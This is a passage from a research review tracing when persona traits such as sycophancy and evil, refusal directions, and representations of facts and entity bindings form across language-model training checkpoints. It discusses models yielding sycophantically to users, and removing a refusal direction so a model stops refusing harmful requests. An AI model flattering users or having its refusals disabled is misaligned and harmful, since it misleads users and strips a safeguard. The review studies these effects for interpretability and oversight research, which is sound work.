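| 8.4 billion | no vector | no vector | no vector | no vector |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | no vector |
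| 21 billion | (+8.7) | (+8.8) | +13.6 | (+1.2) |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| Final base model | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +32.3 | +41.5 | (+2.5) | +23.3 |
| After preference optimisation | +17.2 | +26.1 | +17.8 | +11.0 |
| Finished assistant | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues took their first vectors from step 3,000, which they give as 0.22% of pretraining. As controls, they steered five checkpoints with random directions and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. Both controls had almost no effect, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. This is good evidence that the directions are specific to the traits. The results also conflict with studies that find steering works only late in training, and a later section compares them.

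### Which trait comes first?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that each trait has its own onset, with evil "shallow and ubiquitous online" and already saturated by about 12 billion tokens, and humour barely present even at the end. They first found vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness at the same checkpoint. The effect of the evil vector then doubled by 29.4 billion tokens, so evil had not saturated by 12 billion.

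The order also depends on how strictly we define onset. This table gives the token count, in billions, at which each trait meets each of three criteria.

| Trait | First vector | First significant effect | Significant from then until the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Evil | 12.6 | 12.6 | 29.4 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 | 12.6 | 126 |
| Humorous | 21 | 29.4 | 2,970 |

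On the strictest criterion, impoliteness appears first and evil second. But the effects vary widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and each test uses only 20 situations, so I would not read much into the order of the first three traits. The evidence that humour appears last is stronger. Humour was given a smaller push, which probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, because the same push raised humour by 23 points in the fine-tuned model.

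The proposed reason for the order is that traits appear sooner if they are common in the training text and simple to express, but the researchers measured neither frequency nor simplicity. The closest measurement, for sycophancy only, comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far the activations for OLMo 3's training texts extend along a sycophancy direction. Almost none of the sampled pretraining texts reached the top 2.5% of the pooled sample, compared with 6.2% of the fine-tuning examples. This is only a rough measure of how common sycophancy is, because the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and named people. It also doesn't compare sycophancy with evil or humour.

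### What the method can't date

Extracting a persona vector requires the model to write coherent text that shows the trait. At 4.2 billion tokens, OLMo 3 couldn't write coherently about any of the four characters. At 8.4 billion, its continuations for evil and humour were coherent but didn't show either trait. The first directions had formed by 12.6 billion tokens, but they may have formed much earlier, when this method couldn't have detected them.

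The point in pretraining where a trait vector is first found probably depends on the prompts too. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried dialogues and short stories instead of character descriptions. In the final base model, 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter with descriptions, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues. With dialogues alone, they would probably have found the first vector later in pretraining.

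Researchers could avoid this problem by running the same prewritten texts through every checkpoint, as probe studies do. They could then compute a vector even at step 0, although they would need to control for the words in the texts.

The judge is a further source of doubt, because the same model selects the texts behind each vector and scores the result. Human raters agreed with it 91% of the time, but they compared only easy pairs, in which it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Selecting the texts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead gave nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93. Even so, a difference of a few points between checkpoints means little.

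### Do early vectors work in the finished assistant?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that early vectors still steer the post-trained model, and they take this as support for the persona selection model. The effects on OLMo 3's post-trained model, again in points, are much less uniform than this finding suggests.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
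| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | (+0.8) | no vector |
| 210 billion | +5.2 | +9.0 | (−0.1) | +0.2 |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Final base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

Only the sycophantic vector has a clear effect from the start. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but of only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. Impolite vectors have no significant effect until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

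The earliest vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is consistent with a direction that is only partly formed. Random directions would be almost perpendicular, so the similarity is well above chance, but an early vector's component along the final direction is only about 30% of its length. If steering effects were proportional to that share, the earliest evil vector would move the assistant by 3.4 points. This method greatly overestimates the measured effect for evil and underestimates it for sycophancy, so the cosine is a poor predictor of whether a vector will transfer.

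The content of the vectors also changes as training goes on. The evil continuations used to compute them more often show cruelty for pleasure, and the sycophantic ones less often avoid a problem by being indirect.

At the same layer and steering strength, even the final base model's vectors have only 58% of the effect of the assistant's own vectors for evil, 35% for sycophantic and 13% for humorous. Post-training may have changed the directions, or an assistant that follows instructions may produce cleaner examples. Either way, the results support the claim that post-training builds on directions from pretraining, but they are weaker evidence that it only selects among them.

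The effects of the individual stages are also hard to interpret. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that suppression happens mostly at preference optimisation, because the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors drop there. But they drop from a peak after supervised fine-tuning to roughly the base model's level or above it. The fine-tuned model's own impolite vector barely makes it ruder, yet a vector from the end of the first pretraining stage raises its rudeness by 36 points. The second test steered the model more strongly and at a later layer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, fine-tuning may have made rude examples harder to collect without removing the model's ability to be rude.

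### The Apertus replication

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B and again found usable vectors from the first checkpoint. That checkpoint falls at 210 billion tokens, about 17 times as much text as it took for usable vectors to appear in OLMo 3, so it can't confirm the early onset. It does show that trait directions exist in another base model. The sycophancy vector had no significant effect until 630 billion tokens, and humour was easier to steer than in OLMo 3.

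Transfer to the finished Apertus assistant improved with training. The effect of sycophantic vectors rose from 3.5 points (not significant) to 29.8, and that of impolite vectors rose from 9.4 to 28.7. Evil vectors stayed weak, never exceeding 9.2 points. Their trend over training is hard to interpret because the researchers halved the steering strength between the early and late checkpoints.

### A sycophantic character and a sycophantic model

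A model can write flattering characters without flattering its user, and in OLMo 3 the two behaviours seem to develop at very different times. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophancy toward the user at 741 checkpoints of 30 model lineages. They gave the model a short moral story, wrote a verdict in the assistant's turn, and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Their measure is how much more likely the model is to abandon the verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

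The tendency to yield to users measured 24 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 at the end of the first pretraining stage. It rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction-style data was added. The sycophantic persona vector had existed for nearly six trillion tokens by then. Apertus 8B stayed between 8 and 26 points throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 at supervised fine-tuning. The 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon already yielded to users at its first available checkpoint. The timing therefore seems to depend on each model's training data, although Huang and Cai can't isolate which part of the data matters.

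Simpler forms of sycophancy can appear much sooner. Huang and Cai describe a study of OLMo 2 in which an answer suggested in the prompt began to sway the model within a few billion tokens. Following a suggested answer may require little more than copying. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five lineages and separates deference to a suggested answer from giving up a correct one when challenged. Huang and Cai report that giving up a correct answer was largely absent from the base models but present after post-training.

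This distinction helps with a disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models generally give in to misleading cues much less than post-trained ones, and that base models' activations carry a much weaker signal of the cue. Yang and colleagues attribute sycophancy to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference optimisation. Both findings are consistent with supervised fine-tuning playing a large role. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In OLMo 3, it reduced the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from 78% to 61%, but raised a measure of flattering, evasive advice from 53% to 84%.

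"The sycophancy direction" can also mean different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed theirs from stories about Alex, while Yang and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice answers that differ only in whether the final letter agrees with the user. Yang and colleagues' direction made two finished assistants more sycophantic in open-ended answers, by 20 and 27 points out of 100, but raised OLMo 3's score by less than a point. Researchers could tell whether the early vector represents a kind of character or an early form of the model's own behaviour by computing both directions at the same early checkpoints and testing each on stories and on disagreements with a user.

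## Does refusal form during pretraining or afterwards?

Base models represent harm and moral content, and some refuse harmful requests, so some refusal behavior forms during pretraining. But the direction that controls refusal in a finished assistant usually differs a great deal from its nearest counterpart in the base model, which suggests that this direction forms mostly during post-training.

### Recognising harm and refusing

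A model asked how to hide business income from the tax authority may represent the request as harmful and still answer it. A base model often answers, since a question like this on a web forum may well get a helpful reply.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the one for refusal. They note that a model may refuse an instruction even when it internally represents that instruction as harmless. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing whether the model represented the request as harmful.

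*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, but notes that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. This is unclear because researchers usually compute the direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. In a chat model, these requests differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse. In a base model that answers nearly everything, they differ in harm, topic and wording but hardly at all in refusal. The same calculation can therefore yield a direction that represents mostly refusal in a chat model and mostly harm in a base model.

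### Moral content and refusal in OLMo 3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracks both moral content and refusal in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. For moral content, it uses three directions, each the difference in means between moral and neutral texts from one source: short stories about people's actions, fables, or everyday moral judgements. These directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. For refusal, it contrasts harmful with harmless requests, which gives a refusal direction in the finished assistant and a precursor in the base model.

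| Cosine between | Moral subspace | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint and the final base model | 0.869 (step 1,000) | 0.93 (start of the last stage of pretraining) |
| The end of pretraining and the final base model | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| The base model and the post-trained model | 0.757 | 0.155 |

By step 1,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, the moral subspace was close to its orientation at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and it stayed there through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

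The refusal precursor also settled into a stable direction, but not the one the assistant ends up using. Across 13 checkpoints from the third and last stage of pretraining, its cosine with the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. This is above chance, since 95% of random directions with a similar spread to the activations score below 0.070. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agree almost perfectly (reliability 0.99).

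### What these cosines can and cannot show

Post-training changed the refusal contrast much more than the moral one. Between the base model and a post-trained one, the score is 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson instead compares the 0.155 with a score of 0.999 for moral content. But the 0.999 comes from comparing the base model with itself at the end of pretraining, when any direction that has stopped moving would score close to 1, as the refusal precursor also does.

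The cosine of 0.869 at step 1,000 is more informative about pretraining because it shows that the direction formed early, though not what the direction represents. A probe for moral content scored 100% at every checkpoint tested, which suggests that the moral and neutral texts are easy to tell apart. The probe may be separating them by their words alone, as with the harm probes that scored highly on an untrained network.

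A low cosine between the precursor and the final refusal direction does not mean that the model had to learn to recognise harm after pretraining. Suppose harm and refusal have perpendicular directions. In the base model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones by one unit along the harm direction, so subtracting the means gives (1, 0). Post-training leaves that difference alone but makes the model prepare a refusal, which adds six units along the refusal direction. The subtraction now gives (1, 6), and the cosine between the two results is

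1 / √(1² + 6²) = 0.16.

This is close to the value in OLMo 3, even though the hypothetical model's recognition of harm has not changed. The OLMo 3 measurement could therefore reflect an inherited representation of harm combined with a large new component for refusal.

Other results in the study also fit the interpretation that the precursor partly represents harm. The precursor's overlap with the moral subspace is 0.33, slightly above the 0.29 expected by chance, whereas the finished refusal direction's overlap is 0.14, well below its chance level of 0.26.

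The choice of token may also lower the cosine. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the moral directions over the words of a text, but measured refusal at a control token just before the assistant's answer. A base model has had little training to gather information about a request at that token, because the chat format is normally introduced in post-training. Some of the change may therefore be in what the model stores at that token. Comparing harmful and harmless requests at the words of the requests themselves would help separate this from other changes.

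The 13 checkpoints also cover only the end of pretraining. They show that the precursor was not turning towards the final refusal direction at that point, but they don't show when the precursor formed.

### Does the finished refusal depend on moral content?

If post-training only connected an existing moral representation to a new output, refusal should respond to most of the moral content in a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by swapping part of the model's activations between paired requests and measuring how far its refusal signal moved. In one pair, the first request was for help embezzling from an employer and the second was for help handling the employer's money honestly.

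In OLMo 3, swapping only the moral part, represented by 16 directions, reproduced 24% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on a signal for moral judgement. Most of the effect on refusal therefore came from outside the moral directions, and a single direction for harm accounted for about as much of that effect as all 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral part reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so the pattern in OLMo 3 does not hold in every model.

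Even in OLMo 3 the difference is uncertain. In a test on 42 pairs, the share of each effect that the moral subspace reproduces differed by 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

The models differed in a similar way when refusal was disabled. Disabling it left moral judgement nearly unchanged in OLMo 3 but cut Llama's moral judgement accuracy from 75% to 60%. An assistant can therefore lose its refusals and keep its moral judgement, but how much of that judgement it keeps depends on the model.

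### Refusal across the stages of post-training

The low cosine in OLMo 3 doesn't show at which stage of post-training the refusal direction began to affect refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the first stage at which removing the direction reduces refusals, using the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction reduced refusals. The reduction was much larger after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, although the direction had barely changed since fine-tuning.

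This shows that a working refusal direction exists by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The base-model result is weaker evidence, because removing a direction can't much reduce refusals in a model that almost never refuses, whatever the direction represents. Adding the direction would better test whether it can already make the base model refuse. The released checkpoints also differ in data and training objective, so comparing them can't isolate what caused the later increase.

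Labunets also offers an explanation of why training on refusals would produce one dominant direction. Consider the first token of a refusal, such as "I" in "I'm sorry". The model gives each possible token k a score, which is the dot product of its last activation with a vector w_k (plus a constant). Training raises the probability of the first refusal token, r. The change to the last activation that would do this fastest is

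w_r − Σ p_k w_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The first term pulls the activation towards the vector for the refusal token, and the second pushes it away from the average of what the model would otherwise have predicted.

If the refusals to requests about fraud, weapons and malware all start with "I", the first term is identical for all of them. Very different requests then get pushed the same way. Labunets measures how widely the targets spread with their stable rank, roughly the number of directions that matter. For the first tokens alone it has a simple form:

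stable rank = 1 ÷ (share of the most common first token)

Labunets fine-tuned the assistant to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry prompts, varying the number of refusal openings from 1, where every refusal started the same way, to 16, where 16 openings were equally common. With more openings, the activations on refused prompts spread over more directions, and removing a single direction had less effect.

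This is good evidence that the wording of refusals shapes the refusal direction, at least in one small model. It is also a reason to expect the refusal direction to differ from the harm direction, since part of the refusal direction comes from the words the assistant is about to write. The evidence is less complete for the middle layers, where researchers usually find the refusal direction. In those layers, the strongest axis of the changes that training would make has an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

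The refusal direction depends on the training method as well as the wording. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse by imitating answers, imitating answers preceded by safety reasoning, or preferring good answers to bad ones. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training on reasoning produced the most distinctive direction. The preference method used fewer prompts than the others, so the data may explain some of its difference, but both imitation methods started from the same prompts.

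### Truth transfers to the assistant better than refusal does

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether post-training changes every direction by comparing the truth and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and two assistants built from it. One assistant had only supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3, an open training set, and the other was Meta's own Instruct model. The two were trained separately from the same base model, so the first is not an earlier stage of the second.

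Truth directions barely changed between the base and Instruct models. A probe fitted to the base model classified true and false statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences of less than four percentage points on six datasets. The base model's truth direction was also about as effective as the assistants' own directions at flipping their verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

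Refusal directions transferred much less well. The table shows the percentage of requests refused when Du and colleagues removed a direction on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones.

| Model and requests | No change | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful | 21 | 17 | (same) |
| Base, harmless | 1 | 59 | (same) |
| Fine-tuned, harmful | 99 | 79 | 99 |
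| Fine-tuned, harmless | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Instruct, harmful | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Instruct, harmless | 0 | 100 | 8 |

Removing the base model's direction hardly affected either assistant, so their refusals do not depend on it. This is the comparison's strongest evidence for a new mechanism. But adding the same direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and the fine-tuned model 85%. Du and colleagues call its transfer to the assistants limited, a description that fits the Instruct model much better than the fine-tuned one.

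One explanation is that the base model's direction represents harm. Adding it would make a harmless request look harmful, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests would then refuse. The Instruct model should have done the same, but it refused only 8% of requests. The direction may have been added too weakly for that model, or its representation of harm may have changed more.

The comparison also favours truth because a truth direction can keep its meaning across the base and post-trained models more easily than a refusal direction can. For truth, the researchers gave every model four worked examples and asked for a verdict, which both base and post-trained models can do. But the base model refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" comes mostly from requests it would have answered.

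### Base models that refuse

The strongest evidence that refusal forms during pretraining is that base models already refuse many harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

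In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

Text written by AI assistants is an obvious possible source. By the time developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the web contained many ChatGPT transcripts, including refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, used instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in pretraining, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered out "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Labunets's account of the first token would apply here too, because a document in which "I'm sorry" follows a harmful request pushes activations the same way in pretraining as in fine-tuning. Developers can also add refusals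 to pretraining on purpose, which a later section covers.

AI-written text can't explain every case, because the LLaMA 1 base model refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering the base model with its own refusal direction often made it claim that it did not understand or was unable to help, and removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Chat training seems to have changed refusal more in LLaMA 1 than in the two newer models, but some of the difference could be because LLaMA 1 is less capable.

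A follow-up comment reports that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format. It refused all of them when the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were again statements that it was unable to do the task. A base model continues the kind of document its prompt resembles, and human assistants in ordinary text sometimes decline requests, so a base model's refusal rate depends partly on the prompt.

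Kissane and colleagues counted answers as refusals if they began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which would include some confused replies. Base models, like assistants, can also refuse harmless prompts by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, while the Gemma 2 base model refused 0.4%. Qwen3's pretraining data seems to have taught the model to refuse on superficial cues before Nguyen and colleagues trained it to refuse anything.

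### How the definitions produce the disagreement

Some models learn to write refusals such as "I can't help with that" during pretraining, though how often they refuse varies with their data and the prompt. The evidence suggests that the direction on which the finished assistant's refusals depend forms later, during post-training. Both can be true because a model can learn to write refusals before it reliably connects them to harmful requests.

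The transfer experiments seem to conflict mainly because they transferred refusal directions opposite ways between base and chat models. Kissane and colleagues applied chat models' directions to base models, which tests whether a base model can respond to the chat model's refusal signal. It can if pretraining has taught it to write refusals. Du and colleagues applied base models' directions to chat models, which tests whether the chat model still relies on the base model's signal. They included the same Qwen and Gemma models and again found limited transfer. A base model may therefore be able to use the chat model's refusal direction even though the chat model makes little use of the base model's.

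The harm-category study described earlier is consistent with this. In OLMo 3, directions from pretraining changed the finished assistant's refusals much less than directions from post-training did. But OLMo 3's base model has only a weak precursor to refusal, and a base model trained on many assistant transcripts might have a stronger one. The timing of refusal is therefore likely to vary more between models than the timing of sentiment, which all models can learn from ordinary text.

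Pretraining also continues to influence refusal after post-training has installed it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many base models the same safety training. The rates at which two of the resulting assistants failed to refuse particular prompts correlated at 0.984 if they shared a pretraining run, but at only 0.811 if they came from separate runs on the same data.

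## When do models represent facts about the world and the state of a situation?

A language model stores some facts in its weights, such as which country Lyon is in or when Socrates lived. It has to infer others from the text it is given, such as who holds the key by the end of a story. Someone overseeing a model can tell a lie from a mistake only by finding out whether the model has stored the relevant fact. To follow what an AI agent is doing, the overseer would also want to know how the model represents its situation, including which job belongs to which file and whether it treats a conversation as a test.

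Models learn to do simple look-ups within the first hundred billion training tokens, probably starting with stored facts. Comparing two stored facts, or finding the right example in a prompt by its meaning, takes several hundred billion tokens and a larger model.

### Place and time

Linear probes for place and time come from work on fully trained models. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used the base Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. It ran names through each model, recorded the activation at each name's last token, and fit a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations.

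No published study appears to have run these probes across a language model's checkpoints. Such a study would need a step-0 baseline, because a probe can partly succeed even on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe on a model of Manhattan's streets predicted the latitude of unseen intersections with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.988. A probe on an untrained network of the same design still reached 0.534, perhaps because the inputs for nearby intersections resemble each other. Place names could reveal location in a similar way, because fragments such as "San" and "burg" hint at a region.

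The best timing for stored facts therefore comes from what models write. In the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia described earlier, recall of simple facts first rose clearly between 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Answers that are places may also be easier to date than others. In 40 snapshots of the first 7-billion-weight OLMo, *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that the model's top answer fluctuated less when the correct answer was a place than when it was a person. (A later section on data frequency covers linear maps from a subject to a fact about it.)

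### Which country is larger?

Using two stored facts together takes much longer. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked OLMo 2 checkpoints questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choice from three quantities:

- how much more often the training data had mentioned one country than the other by then
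- a constant preference for the country named first or second
- how much larger one country really is

France has about 212 million mentions in the data and Brazil has 67 million, so the frequency term is log₁₀(212/67) = 0.50 in France's favour. The area term is log₁₀(0.55/8.51) = −1.19, which favours Brazil. Chan and colleagues then removed each quantity in turn and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

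Early checkpoints mostly chose the country with more mentions. Later ones favoured whichever country was in a particular position in the question. The countries' true areas began to influence the choice at about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model, but never did in the two smaller models. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

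| Tokens | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| about 400 billion | 51% | 64% | 62% | 73% |
| about 1 trillion | 46% | 62% | 68% | 80% |
| End of first stage | 61% | 65% | 74% | 85% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show when models acquire this ability. The 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate at 9 billion tokens than at the end of training, and the 13-billion-parameter model was about as accurate at 9 billion tokens as at 1 trillion. Large countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so choosing the more familiar name often gives the right answer. When the question asked for the smaller item, choosing that name was usually wrong. At 9 billion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model still relied mainly on frequency in eight of nine such comparison tasks,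 which covered films, people and universities as well as countries.

A probe for area could make the same mistake. If the activations encoded only how often a country had appeared, a linear probe could still reach an R² of 0.62² = 0.38. When Chan and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, frequency dominated most tasks within 200 steps, or 0.4 billion tokens. A checkpoint study of stored facts should therefore report how well frequency alone predicts the label.

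The figure of 400 billion tokens is best read as the latest point by which the model had stored the areas. The task requires the model to retrieve two areas and compare them, and each area may have been readable long before the model could do this. Ordinary text contains few such comparisons, which could account for much of the delay. A 163-million-parameter model trained on about a billion tokens of ordinary text never learned the task. When one token in a thousand came from worked comparisons, the model began to use true area in its choices after about 2,500 steps. But the worked comparisons also taught the model which countries are large, so this experiment can't separate learning the facts from learning to compare them.

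### Who has which task?

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks how Pythia represents a simple kind of situation during training. Each prompt assigns a one-word task to each of six entities, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The pairings are random and new in every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them. A linear probe predicts which of 25 possible tasks is correct from the activation at the end of the question.

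Guessing at random among all 25 tasks would be right 4% of the time. The stricter baseline is 16.7%, the accuracy of a probe that detects only which six tasks are in the prompt and picks one of them at random. To do better, a probe needs information about which task goes with which entity (the binding).

The accuracy of a probe at a fixed middle layer rose over training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, ending between 65% and 71%. The rank correlations between accuracy and training step were 0.89, 1.00 and 0.96, respectively. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy showed no reliable trend and ended close to one in six. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of the duplicated files described earlier. They found a similar rise in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but the code for that probe is missing, so nobody can check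 how the layer was chosen.

A rank correlation shows that accuracy rose, but not when. The study's counts for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model are more informative. They show how often the probe was right when the model's answer was wrong, for 400 prompts at each of four checkpoints.

| Step | Tokens | Model answers correctly | Probe correct on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 18% | 23% |
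| 8,000 | 17 billion | 20% | 23% |
| 32,000 | 67 billion | 24% | 51% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 32% | 83% |

Almost all of the improvement came after 17 billion tokens. Before that, the model did little better than picking one of the six listed tasks at random. There is still no clear onset, because in a second implementation, which scored all the prompts, the probe already beat chance (one in six) at the first checkpoint. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 97%.

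The probes may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In another test, Ravulapalli and Chadha used different templates for training and testing and read the last layer instead of a middle one. On examples the final checkpoint got wrong, this probe was right only 14% of the time. The drop may have several causes, since the layer also changed and the probe had only 20 training examples per task. Still, an overseer would need a probe that works when the prompt is reworded.

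These prompts also state every binding explicitly, and nothing changes afterwards. If someone in a story moves the key, the model has to update its representation of where the key is. On a task where objects move between boxes, the same kind of probe recovered the original contents 54 to 87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29% of the time. A probe that seems to read the current situation may therefore be reading what the text said at the start. No study reviewed here measures when during pretraining models start to represent updated states.

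### Can a smaller model follow a story?

The flat result at 410 million weights seems to conflict with Drożdż and Heilbron's *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026). They wrote short stories in which a character moves objects between a bag, a box, a drawer and a basket, and compared the probabilities that a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. The fully trained 410-million-weight Pythia reached the human level of 79%. Scores across the Pythia family ranged from 54% at 70 million weights to 90% at 12 billion.

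Choosing between two continuations is much easier than picking one task out of 25, and copying words from the story may be enough for some examples. In several of the published examples, the incorrect continuation takes the object from a place that the story never mentioned. In one story, a photo goes into a bag, and the incorrect continuation has the character take it from a drawer. A model that only favours words already in the story would choose correctly. Success on the harder examples, in which the incorrect place is where the object used to be, is better evidence of tracking. The result shows that small models can follow some stories by 300 billion tokens, but a size threshold for "entity tracking" depends heavily on the test.

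### From copying a label to choosing it by meaning

Copying is also the earliest stage in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies how models learn from examples in a prompt. The models were shown short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. For example, sentences about food might be labeled "foo" and sentences praising a film "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence about a steak.

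In finished models with 3 to 4 billion weights, they traced the computation through attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as food, into the activation at its label. At the end of the prompt, heads in later layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them to the output. If no label has occurred twice, these heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing, so the model outputs no label.

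Gao and Gao looked for three of these behaviours in OLMo 2 checkpoints.

| Behaviour | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | by 21 billion tokens | by 42 billion |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | between 315 and 839 billion | by 42 billion |
| Retrieves the label of the matching class | not by 4 trillion | by 630 billion |

They argue that each step depends on the previous one. Withholding switches copying off, so the model must already be able to copy. Retrieval by class uses the same copying, but it also needs the class stored at each label so that later heads can match it.

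This explains why copying comes first, but it is a weaker explanation of why withholding comes before retrieval. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it learned to retrieve labels by class without learning to withhold them, unless the training data penalised retrieval when no label repeated. The order of the last two steps in OLMo 2 may therefore depend on its training data.

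Neither model shows all three steps separately. The smaller one never reaches the third, and the larger one had the first two by its earliest tested checkpoint. Each measurement uses only 30 prompts of each kind. At 630 billion tokens, the larger model was right on about 20 of the 30 (67%), and random guessing would do at least that well 5% of the time. Its average preference for the correct label was still positive at the end of training, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

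The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model stayed at chance on this task at all six checkpoints tested, even though a probe can read its bindings well. Models seem to find an entry more easily by its exact name than by its meaning.

### Chess positions and hidden states

Representations of the state of a situation are easier to study in small models trained on artificial data, because researchers know the true state exactly. The timings don't transfer to language models, but the order of the stages may be informative. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess model first learned to move only its own pieces, then to produce one legal move, and then to give high probability to all the legal moves. Most of the change came in the first million steps. This evidence comes from the model's moves, so it doesn't show when the model began to represent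 the board.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked at activations directly. They generated text from processes with hidden states and asked whether a transformer represents the belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should compute:

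- chance that this was the fixed 1: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
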